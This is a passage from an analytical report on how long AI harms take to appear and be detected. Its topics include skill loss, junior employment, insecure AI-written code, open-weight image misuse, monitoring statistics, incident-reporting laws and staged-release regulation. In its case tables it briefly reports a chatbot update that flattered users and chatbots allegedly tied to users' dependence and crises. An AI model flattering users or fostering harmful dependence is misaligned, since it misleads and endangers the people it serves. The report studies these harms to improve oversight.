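If AI did cause the drop, the effect took at most three months to appear. The data were complete by March 2022 and the results came out in August 2025, so most of the delay came from analysis and publication. Any resulting cancers would take longer to appear, because an adenoma often takes ten years or more to become cancer, and most never do. Hospitals would need at least ten years of records to connect a cancer in 2032 with a doctor's habits in 2022.

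Doctors' loss of skill also stays hidden as long as the AI works. In *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients with AI help and 35.9% without it. A hospital that never turned the tool off would see better results throughout and might come out ahead. It would discover the loss only when the tool failed or a doctor moved to a clinic without one. Suh and colleagues cite a similar pattern in Ehsan and colleagues' year-long study of cancer specialists, in which immediate performance gains concealed a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment.

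There is firmer causal evidence that students who use AI may fail to learn a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani et al. (2024) gave nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than a control group in practice, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. Students whose chatbot gave teacher-designed hints did 127% better in practice and about as well as the control group on the exam. The harm appeared as soon as the students took the exam, and the hint-based design largely prevented it.

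Skill grows with practice and fades with disuse, so more practice should restore an expert's lost ability, although none of these studies tested how quickly. A trainee who has always worked with AI has less skill to restore.

### Fewer openings for early-career workers

By spring 2025, the American press was reporting that recent graduates were struggling to find work, and some commentators blamed AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The fall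 was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

The comparison controlled for anything that affected all of a firm's workers alike, such as a drop in sales, but it could not rule out every other cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back, which may have hurt junior programmers more than senior ones. The decline also began within months of ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganised their work around it.

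Other data show little or no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, but the estimates ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 2%. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, cites evidence from French firms that adopting AI can raise employment on average, though the effect depends on how a firm uses it. These findings don't contradict the payroll study outright, because workers who keep their jobs can do well while firms hire fewer beginners. But a 13% relative decline in one group is far from proof that AI is reducing employment overall.

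The payroll study came out almost three years after the decline began. Its data had existed all along, so the delay was again mainly in detecting the harm. The public response has been modest. Since March 2025, for example, New York has asked firms that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, which helps to measure the harm but does not help people who have lost their jobs.

### A model of limited retraining capacity

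Levy Yeyati uses a mathematical model to examine whether the speed at which AI displaces workers matters if the final amount of automation is fixed. In the model, AI eventually takes over 35% of work tasks, and firms have already made 10% of that change at the start. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path. Both paths displace about 31.5% of the workforce.

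Displaced workers join a queue for retraining. The queue is a stock, and it changes as follows:

change in queue = newly displaced − retrained − those who leave the labour force

The number retrained each year depends on the length of the queue, U, and on the capacity of the retraining system, Z:

retrained per year = Z(1 − e^(−1.26U/Z))

When the queue is short, this comes to about 1.26U, and a worker takes about nine and a half months on average to retrain and find a job. As the queue grows, the number retrained approaches a maximum of Z. At the resulting rates, the average wait is 1.4 years if the queue equals one year's capacity and about three years if it equals three years' capacity.

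In the main scenario, the system can retrain at most 2.6% of the workforce a year. Displacement peaks at that rate on the slow path, but on the fast path it peaks at 8.75%, more than three times the capacity, so the queue for retraining grows quickly. Waiting becomes less worthwhile because retraining takes longer and because many retrained workers then enter the remaining occupations close together, which temporarily lowers wages there. As a result, more workers who have an alternative, such as disability insurance or early retirement, leave the queue.

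In the model, the share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force rises from 8% on the slow path to 26% on the fast one, or from about 2.5% to 8% of the whole workforce. Levy Yeyati set the model to give 8% on the slow path to match a January 2024 American survey of displaced workers, so only the rise is a prediction.

The size of the rise depends on retraining capacity, which Levy Yeyati assumes rather than measures. With half the capacity, the shares are 24% and 45%. The 35% of tasks is also an assumption. Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. In the main scenario, a 7.2% gain in labour productivity would offset the social cost of the faster path, counting the value of the time of those who stop working. The gains Levy Yeyati takes from OECD studies range from 4.1% to 9.4%, so the faster path may or may not be worthwhile. If retraining capacity grew by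 5% a year, the gain needed would fall only to 6.5%.

The number of people retrained misleads an official monitoring the system. On the fast path, it rises to its maximum and stays there while the queue and the number of people giving up keep growing. Retraining capacity is limited, like the department store door that lets out only so many people a minute.

In the model, however, adoption can be too fast even if no one misjudges a delay. Workers foresee everything correctly, but a firm that displaces a worker does not pay for the longer wait it imposes on others in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, that cost is 1.29 years of average earnings per displaced worker, and five years later it is 0.46 years. A firm might know this and still automate at the peak, which would be a problem of incentives rather than overshoot.

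### Security flaws in AI-written code

A security flaw does no harm until someone exploits it, which can take years. Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, entered the code in 2013 and became public in December 2021. People wrote that code, but flaws in AI-written code can also go undiscovered for years.

Researchers measured security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, soon after its preview opened in June 2021. By August, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) had tested it on 89 tasks in which programmers often make security mistakes. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Because the researchers chose risky tasks and did not give them to human programmers, the figure is weak evidence of how Copilot performs in ordinary work or whether people would have done better.

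Studies disagree on how much AI assistants affect the security of the code people write. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave security tasks to 47 people. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had 58 students write a program in C, and those with an assistant made serious security mistakes at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Both studies used models that are now very old. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 newer models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) and found a known type of flaw in 45% of the code samples. Newer and larger models did no better, though the tasks again made mistakes likely.

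Flaws accumulate whenever programmers add them faster than they find and fix them. AI can therefore increase the number of flaws even if its code is as safe as a person's, because there is more of it. It can also reduce the number by helping to find and repair flaws. GitHub added a filter for some common insecure patterns to Copilot in February 2023, 20 months after the preview, but the filter could not repair code already in use. None of these studies tracked how often attackers exploited AI-written code, so the evidence that AI tools produce flaws is much stronger than the evidence of how much harm results.

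### Misuse of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so its developer can stop offering it but cannot delete existing copies. Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions, was released this way in August 2022, and offenders soon used it to produce sexual images of children. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* (June 2023) that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the files in the abuse communities they examined, but that the share had grown steadily since the model's release. That October, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material, reported in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* that its analysts had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single forum in one month and judged nearly 3,000 of them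 criminal under British law.

This harm is closely connected to open models, because users can remove the safety filter and retrain a model on pictures of a particular child. The images almost never disappear, since people copy them. In November 2022 Stability AI, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, released a version trained on data with sexual images filtered out, but many users kept the older versions. In August 2024 Runway, another of the companies, removed version 1.5 from the main site that hosted it, but this had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

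For other kinds of misuse, the case against open models has been less clear. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that the risk from open models should be compared with what a criminal could already do using closed models, search engines and existing software. They found too little research to show how much risk open models added for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they did not conclude that open models were safe. They were assessing the models of early 2024, which were much weaker than those now available to download.

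### The cases compared

| Case | Release | First report | First measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April 2025 | Usage and feedback, 25–27 April 2025 | 27–28 April 2025 |
| Chatbot dependence and crises | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Suit over a death, August 2025 | Five-week trial, July–August 2024 | Changes to GPT-5, August–October 2025 |
| Skill loss in colonoscopy | Late 2021 at the Polish centres | August 2025 | Data to March 2022, published August 2025 | None in the study |
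| Early-career jobs | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Press, spring 2025 | August 2025 | New York's layoff question, March 2025 |
| Flawed code | Copilot preview, June 2021 | August 2021 | August 2021 | Filter, February 2023 |
| Open-weight image misuse | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | June 2023 | June 2023 | Filtered version, November 2022 |

These dates are approximate, and "first" means the earliest among the events described here. Two of the responses came before the first measurement. New York began to ask about automation before anyone had good figures on early-career jobs, and Stability AI filtered its training data seven months before Thiel and colleagues reported their findings. People can act on a forecast, though Stability AI could no longer recall the existing copies.

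Sorted by latency, from shortest to longest, the cases look like this:

| Case | Latency | Can it be undone? | Does it accumulate? | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Hours | Yes, by restoring the old model | Hardly, in a few days | Firm |
| Open-weight image misuse | Short once someone has the model | No | Yes, with almost no outflow | Firm for images, unclear for other misuse |
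| Skill loss | Immediate for students, up to 3 months for doctors | Probably, with practice | Yes, through disuse | Firm for students, suggestive for doctors |
| Early-career jobs | Months | Partly, but some people may never return to work | Yes, if people leave faster than they find work | Disputed |
| Chatbot dependence and crises | Unknown, perhaps weeks to years | Dependence perhaps, a death never | Unknown | Alleged for crises, weak for lasting dependence |
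| Flawed code | Up to years before an attack | The flaw yes, the theft of data no | Yes, unless repairs keep up | Firm for flaws, unmeasured for attacks |

Flawed code is the harm most like the beer game, in which players order too much because they overlook beer they have ordered but not yet received. A company that keeps adding code because nothing has gone wrong yet similarly overlooks the attacks that flaws in its existing programs could allow. Unlike the ordered beer, these attacks may never come, and programmers can prevent them by fixing the flaws first.

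Open-weight release resembles Moxnes's fishery, where the boats remained after the catches fell, but it is harder to reverse. A fleet owner can leave boats in port, whereas a developer cannot withdraw a model from people who have downloaded it. Even if harm appears soon after release, people can still misuse their copies, including in ways that no one has invented yet.

The retraining queue also has the right structure, with a stock, a limited outflow and lasting damage. So far it exists only in a model, and the evidence that AI has begun to fill it is disputed. The flattering update does not fit this structure at all. Chatbot dependence would fit if it built up over a year of use, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

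Loss of skill appears early, but the AI's help hides it. Regularly testing doctors or students without the tool would reveal it at once. The long delay for doctors came from analysing and publishing data that already existed, as did the delay for early-career jobs. The third premise therefore holds for some harms and remains unproven for others. Several harms that seem slow to appear were only measured late, and a company could discover those sooner without waiting longer between releases.

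## How long monitoring takes to detect a harm

Suppose a chatbot triggers mania in a few of its users. The harm occurs when a user falls ill, but a doctor who asks only about sleep and medication may never hear of the chatbot, so nobody reports a connection. The hospital counts the admission along with those of people who would have become manic anyway. Health officials will notice a problem only if admissions rise above their usual level. They then have to work out whether the chatbot, a new street drug or a change in record-keeping caused the rise.

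The detection lag is the time from the first illness to an established cause. Better reporting can shorten it, but part of the delay arises because a few cases could be due to chance. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how much evidence a monitor needs.

### When no cases have appeared

If a company tests a system on n people and finds no case of some harm, the risk may still be above zero. When each person has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

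(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If monitoring finds no cases of a harm among n people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 people without a case, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If 100 million people then used the system, a risk of that size would harm about 100,000 of them.

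The rule assumes the company followed every tester until the harm would have appeared. A two-week test therefore puts no limit on how common a harm that takes a year to appear could be, however many people take part. The testers must also resemble the later users, so a panel of healthy adults would not be suitable if the harm mainly affected teenagers.

### When the harm also occurs without AI

People failed exams and had psychotic episodes before chatbots existed, so a monitor looking for harms like these has to show that cases have become more frequent.

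Suppose an illness affects 10 in every 100,000 people a year, and using an AI system raises the rate by 10%, to 11. A *person-year* is one person followed for one year. Suppose also that the monitor knows the background rate exactly, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. It then has to watch enough people to expect this many cases without AI:

(1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.10² ≈ 618

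The first two numbers are the standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and 0.10 is the size of the rise. At 10 cases per 100,000, 618 cases take about 6.2 million person-years to accumulate. With the AI system in use, the count would average 680. Chance typically moves the count by about 25 either way, so the monitor raises the alarm at about 659. Even after an alarm, nobody could tell which 62 of the 680 patients the system had harmed.

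Small effects are very hard to detect because the formula squares the size of the rise. Detecting a 1% rise would take about 620 million person-years, while detecting a doubling would take about 90,000.

A product with 100 million users accumulates 6.2 million person-years in 23 days. Researchers following 10,000 volunteers would need 620 years. The most popular chatbots therefore have more than enough users, and the difficulty is finding out what happens to them. Even with that many users, if the illness takes 12 months to appear, nobody's first year of use provides any evidence.

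The figure of 6.2 million assumes nearly ideal conditions:

| Conditions | Person-years needed to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|
| Known background rate, every case recorded | 6.2 million |
| Only one case in ten recorded | 62 million |
| 100 possible harms tested at once, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 17 million |
| Background rate measured in an equally large group of non-users | 13 million in each group |
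| The same, but 30% of the "non-users" use a rival system with the same effect | 27 million in each group |

More data cannot correct a wrong background rate. If the true rate has risen by 10% since officials measured it, a harmless system will set off the alarm about four times in five. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar failure in the United States, where researchers tested a new monitoring system on two kinds of whooping cough vaccine. Earlier studies had led them to expect more seizures with the older kind, but the data seemed to show the opposite. Recorded seizures had been climbing for years, most likely because data collection had improved.

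### Speed against false alarms

Safety monitors check the data repeatedly as they arrive, because nobody should wait for 618 cases if a system is doing obvious damage after 50. But each check adds another risk of a false alarm. If 52 weekly tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year would be 93%. Weekly tests share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

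The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* describes a common method, MaxSPRT. At each check, the monitor calculates how much better the data fit a raised risk than an unchanged one, and raises an alarm if the result passes a threshold. The monitor sets this threshold in advance, based on the number of checks planned and the data expected at each, to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at the chosen level. Such methods generally assume old data stay the same, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, but later corrections can change them.

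One method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary bet to test whether one group of people files a suspiciously large share of individual reports. Suppose men under 30 make up 10% of users, and the monitor wants to know if they file more than 20% of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each report from a man under 30 increases the gambler's money by 80%, and each report from anyone else reduces it by 20%. If men under 30 file exactly 20% of reports, the bet is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $290 is at most 1 in 290. A monitor who tests 29 groups this way and raises an alarm at $290 has at most a 10% chance of any false alarm.

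If young men file half of the reports, the gambler typically reaches $290 after about 31 reports. With a signal this strong, raising the threshold to $2,900 reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1% and takes only about 13 more reports. The signal is weaker if young men file 30% of reports. Even the best betting strategy then takes about 200 reports to reach $290, so detection is slow at any reasonable threshold.

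Dai, Gradu and colleagues applied their methods to American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the method and how strict it was, they would have identified men aged 18 to 29 as a high-risk group after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. This is fast, but the researchers had chosen to test for myocarditis, which doctors had already begun to describe in individual patients. The methods also compare groups with one another, so they would miss a harm that affected all users equally.

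*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies that monitored vaccines in nearly real time. The reviewers work for Pfizer, a vaccine maker, but they acknowledge the weaknesses. Early data on a shingles vaccine suggested a fivefold rise in Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the rise disappeared as monitoring continued. Some monitors wait 12 weeks for records to become complete before analysing them. The review found no such studies of products other than vaccines. One reason it gives is that vaccine side effects tend to appear within a short, known period after the injection, whereas some harms from other medicines take months or years.

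### Why AI use is harder to follow

A medical record can show both the vaccine a patient received and the illness that followed, but a chatbot user's conversations are held by the company and their diagnosis by the hospital. Linking the two would make the calculations above practical for a large product, but many users would reasonably refuse because it would give someone access to both their private conversations and their medical histories.

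AI companies also replace their products quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things*, it withdrew the model in August 2025, restored it after users objected and retired it permanently in February 2026. A two-year study that began on release day would have ended three months after the model was retired, and OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour before then. The results would still be useful if chatbots in general caused the harm, but if the cause was specific to GPT-4o, they would arrive too late to protect its users and might not apply to its successor.

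A good comparison group is hard to find once hundreds of millions of people use a product, because those who avoid it are likely to differ from users in age, income or health. Some of them will also use a rival product. Many people use several chatbots, perhaps one at work, another for companionship and a third inside a search engine, so even a clear rise in illness may not be traceable to any one company's product.

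### Where reports of AI harm come from

The first thing AI companies can observe is how people use their products. Anthropic's Clio system sorts a batch of conversations with its model Claude into groups of similar ones, which Claude then labels. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) note that Clio is meant to find patterns of use that nobody had thought to look for. Such analysis can cover a whole product within days, but it is limited to what the conversations contain, so it may not show whether a user who stops writing has recovered, switched to a rival or died. Outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

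Public incident databases contain far fewer cases. The AI Incident Database has collected over 1,600 reports, and a monitor run by the OECD has gathered more than 17,000 incidents from the news. The entries are mostly separate news events involving any AI system, so they cannot show how often a particular product harms its users. Newspapers may report a death after months of conversations with a chatbot, but they will not report small harms, such as a student learning slightly less algebra.

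*Aggregated individual reporting*, proposed by Dai, Raji and colleagues, would fill part of this gap. Anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience. A company, one of its business customers or an outside body would combine the reports and act when a pattern emerged. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects already works this way, but Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public equivalent for AI in mainstream use.

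At present, people mostly complain on social media, which makes some harms more visible than others. Complaints about the flattering GPT-4o update spread within days because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A flaw that harms a few people undramatically would attract less attention. Still, online posts can contain early clues. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum in which posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o came out. An analyst could have noticed this almost as it happened, over a year before the first lawsuit over a death. The posts showed a change in use rather than a harm, but they would have been a good reason to start monitoring those users.

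*Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026) automates the search for such clues. Its researchers, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model kept 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI and sorted them into 12 categories. The filter missed few relevant posts, but of 50 kept posts that the researchers checked, only about 35 described such a harm. The model labelled 45% of the posts it kept as user frustration, much of it routine complaints about the product.

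The paper concludes that the system reduces detection time from months to days. The best evidence is about 8,500 posts from people grieving for a discontinued AI companion, which peaked in the weeks when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But the researchers analysed these posts afterwards, when the dates of the withdrawals were public knowledge. They did not test whether the system would have raised an alarm before anyone else, or how many false alarms it would have raised. The withdrawals also hurt people immediately, and users knew what had upset them, which may not be true of slower harms. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the system may detect harm to other groups late or not at all.

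### Reporting deadlines

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and medicine, to report serious incidents. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Authorities then have 7 days to take appropriate measures. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) noted that the Act does not require reports of incidents that are not serious.

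These deadlines probably have little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define and govern high-risk systems until at least December 2027. The reporting duty still formally applies from August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are not yet in force.

Many general-purpose chatbots fall outside the high-risk category, but separate rules cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists reporting deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. Harm to health includes harm to mental health, so these rules could in principle cover a chatbot user's breakdown.

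California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law focuses on catastrophic dangers, such as loss of control over a model, so it would not require developers to report a gradual rise in dependence among users.

All these deadlines start only once a company knows of an incident, so they don't shorten the latency or the time to discover a harm. In the earlier example with a total lag of 18 months, a deadline would affect only the last 3 months. A deadline could discourage companies from looking for harm, because they don't have to report what they don't know. The AI Act counters this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan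 that monitoring.

### The record in drug safety

Drug regulators discover many problems late, even though they have much of what AI monitors lack. A drug's composition stays the same, its makers usually test it in controlled trials before sale, and health records show who took it. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked, for a median of 11.7 years, the 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. The agency took at least one safety action on 71 of them (32%), which could be a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety communication. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

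The 4.2 years is more than twice as long as GPT-4o was available, but it includes the time the harm took to appear and the time the agency took to act, as well as the detection lag. Most of the 123 actions were warnings, and only three were withdrawals. Two-thirds of the drugs had no action.

Problems can emerge sooner when a drug reaches the market on less evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved under a faster procedure from 2011 to 2020, after a median of 2.2 years. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the cancer study also counted less serious warnings. Withdrawing a drug takes much longer. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn for harming patients. The first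 report of a harmful reaction came a median of 4 years after launch, and the first withdrawal came a median of 10 years after launch.

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) is a useful comparison for AI because the harm it caused was already common. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Doctors report few such cases as side effects because heart attacks are common in elderly patients. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) searched British health records to see how early the danger could have been found. They compared patients who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and the higher risk became statistically clear three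 years after launch. It became clear after two years when they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use.

The two-year result, which put the risk at almost four times the normal level, may be too high. The same method gave 1.8 times with all the data, and comparing different patients gave 1.2 times. Comparing patients with their own past can exaggerate the risk of a new product, because people who start using it are more likely to be using it in the later period than in the earlier one. The same bias would affect a similar study of AI users while adoption was growing quickly.

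*The Tell-Tale Heart* found an even earlier sign in Boston, where heart attack admissions at two hospitals had risen unusually high by January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. A similar drug had gone on sale a few months before rofecoxib, so the early rise alone could not have shown which drug was responsible. Both studies were also done in hindsight, when the drug and illness to examine were already known. Someone watching in 2000 would have had to pick out this rise from many others that turned out to mean nothing.

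Still, the British records could have revealed the danger two or three years before the withdrawal, because they showed when each patient received the drug and when each fell ill. A comparable study of a chatbot would have to combine records that AI companies and hospitals now keep separately.

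## What staged release can and cannot reveal

By the time anyone links company and hospital records, millions of people may already have used the product. A company that stages its release hopes to get that evidence while few people are exposed. It can divide the release by number of users, type of user or capability, and this choice determines what it can learn.

Releasing a system to a random 1% of users and then to 10% tests it on people who resemble its eventual users. But a small group will probably include no cases of a rare harm.

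Releasing a system first to one type of user, such as employees, adults or security companies, keeps it away from people who might misuse it or be hurt by it. The early release therefore provides almost no evidence about those people.

A company can also release a weaker version first, or the full version with some functions switched off. This works if the stronger version only does more of the same harm, but it won't reveal new kinds of harm that come from a new ability, because nobody can misuse an ability that the released version lacks.

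### A release in monthly stages

Suppose a system harms 1 in 10,000 users nine months after they start using it, even if they quit before then. The company does not know this. It starts with 10,000 users and, having seen no harm, expands to a total of 100,000 after one month, 1 million after two and 10 million after three. It then adds no more users.

| Month | Total users | Cases expected to appear | Cases committed but not yet visible |
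|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 million | 0 | 100 |
| 3 to 8 | 10 million | 0 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 10 million | 1 | 999 |
| 10 | 10 million | 9 | 990 |
| 11 | 10 million | 90 | 900 |
| 12 | 10 million | 900 | 0 |

By the time the company can expect its first case of harm, about 1,000 cases are already committed. It had no reports of harm at any of its three decisions to expand, just as it would have had none with a harmless system.

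The first case may also come later than month 9. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 10,000 users is harmed, in which case the company would hear of no cases until month 10, when about nine would appear. Starting with 100,000 users would almost remove this risk, since about ten of them would fall ill in month 9. But even with 10 million users in the first stage, no case could appear before month 9.

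Larger stages have another advantage because real latencies vary from person to person. If one case in ten appeared within a month of first use, about ten cases would appear by month 3 among the million people then using the system. A company that recognised them could cancel the expansion to 10 million, leaving about 100 people harmed instead of 1,000.

Suppose again that every case takes nine months to appear, but each stage lasts ten, which leaves one month to investigate. The company stops at the first case. The first stage reveals the harm 63% of the time. If it doesn't, the company expands to 100,000 users, and the harm affects about nine of the new users, so the second stage is very unlikely to miss it too. On average, the harm affects about four people in total.

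With this caution, the system reaches 10 million users after 30 months instead of three. If it was harmless all along, people have lost a great deal of useful service. One long stage of 100,000 users, followed by full release, loses much less. The table measures lost service in user-months, where one user-month is one person's use for one month.

| Plan | Reaches 10 million users | People harmed on average, if the harm is real | Use lost, if the system is harmless |
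|---|---|---|---|
| One-month stages | Month 3 | 1,000 | None |
| Ten-month stages | Month 30 | 4 | 260 million user-months |
| 100,000 users for ten months, then everyone | Month 10 | 10 | 70 million user-months |

Suppose a month's use is worth $1 to each user, and the company puts the chance that such a harm exists at 10%. Compared with one-month stages, the ten-month stages cost about $2.4 million in lost benefits for each case they prevent, and the single long stage costs about $700,000. Either amount would be a low price for preventing a death but far too high for preventing a headache.

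Stages slightly shorter than the latency still help. With eight-month stages, the first case would probably appear a month after the expansion to 100,000, and the harm would affect about 43 people on average. As in the doubling example, the key factor is how much use grows within one latency period.

All these figures assume that the company recognises the first case as harm caused by the system. If the same illness already affects one person in 10,000 every year, a single case can't show that the system caused it, and the company would need results from roughly 100,000 users. This is another reason to prefer one large, long stage to several small ones.

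### Adaptive speed limits

*Learning by doing* means getting evidence from wider use, and *learning by waiting* means getting evidence that comes only with time. Finding a rare, late harm takes both. Extra users cannot make up for too little time, and two years with only 1,000 users would probably not reveal the nine-month harm, because there is only about a 10% chance that it affects any of them.

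*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses how a regulator should control a company when both kinds of learning occur. In its model, a technology has a level, which can stand for how widely people use it or how far a company has developed it. The technology is either good, so that society gains more at higher levels, or bad, so that society loses more, and nobody knows which at the start. Information grows with the level and with time. Some side effects, like the nine-month harm, may become visible only after the technology has spent long enough at a high level.

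The assumption that the level of release can never fall suits open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall, better than a chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers. But withdrawing a chatbot does not undo harm already set in motion, so even that release is partly irreversible.

The company learns at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what the company will discover or how quickly. The company is also more eager to expand than society is, because it either gets an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

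Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period, the regulator uses what it knows so far to work out how far it would expand the technology if it were in control, and forbids the company to go further. Below this cap, the company pays no tax or penalty. The regulator raises the cap faster after good news and holds it steady after bad news.

Their Theorem 1 proves that no other rule they consider, including taxes and fixed quotas, gives society a better guarantee in the worst case. "Worst case" here covers every way the company might learn and every degree to which it might favour expansion. The proof has two parts:

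1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule could then beat the regulator's own best plan, so the value of that plan is the most that any rule can guarantee.
2. The speed limit always achieves at least this value. A company that stays at the cap does exactly what the regulator would have done. A company that holds back has a reason to fear expansion, and because it is keener to expand than society is, society has at least as strong a reason.

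Suppose an expansion would bring society a gain of 100 if the technology is good and a loss of 100 if it is bad, while the company would gain 100 or lose only 20. Society benefits on average only if the chance of a bad technology is below 50%, but the company wants to go ahead as long as that chance is below 83%. If the company chooses to stop, stopping is therefore better for society too. Between 50% and 83%, the company wants to expand even though society would lose on average, and the cap limits how far it can go.

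Theorem 2 addresses whether the regulator would stick to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has reason to replace it later with one that would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the number of possible levels is finite, only the adaptive speed limit has both this property and the worst-case guarantee. For example, a regulator could keep the guarantee while also paying the company to reach the cap, but it would later want to drop the payment because a company with bad news would stop sooner without it.

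The theorems assume that the regulator can observe the level and enforce the cap, that there is one company, and that the company reasons correctly from its information. The experiments on delays cast doubt on the last assumption, but a company that ignored committed harm and always expanded to the cap would still do only what the regulator had planned. The greater danger is that the regulator ignores committed harm when it sets the cap. A speed limit could then permit the one-month stages in the example. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how high the cap should be.

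An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows what can go wrong without a firm cap when a company learns only by doing. If a regulator only taxes development, then in the worst case the company learns nothing at first. Then each further step without a disaster makes the company just optimistic enough to continue, even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Society's losses can then grow without limit.

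### Why economists disagree about speed

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend some kind of speed limit, but other economists disagree about how slowly to go. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) present the slowest path in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove disastrous. If a disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. People learn about the risk only by waiting, so each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

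In the main example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half the sectors using the technology could not give it up. The chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. The formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years.

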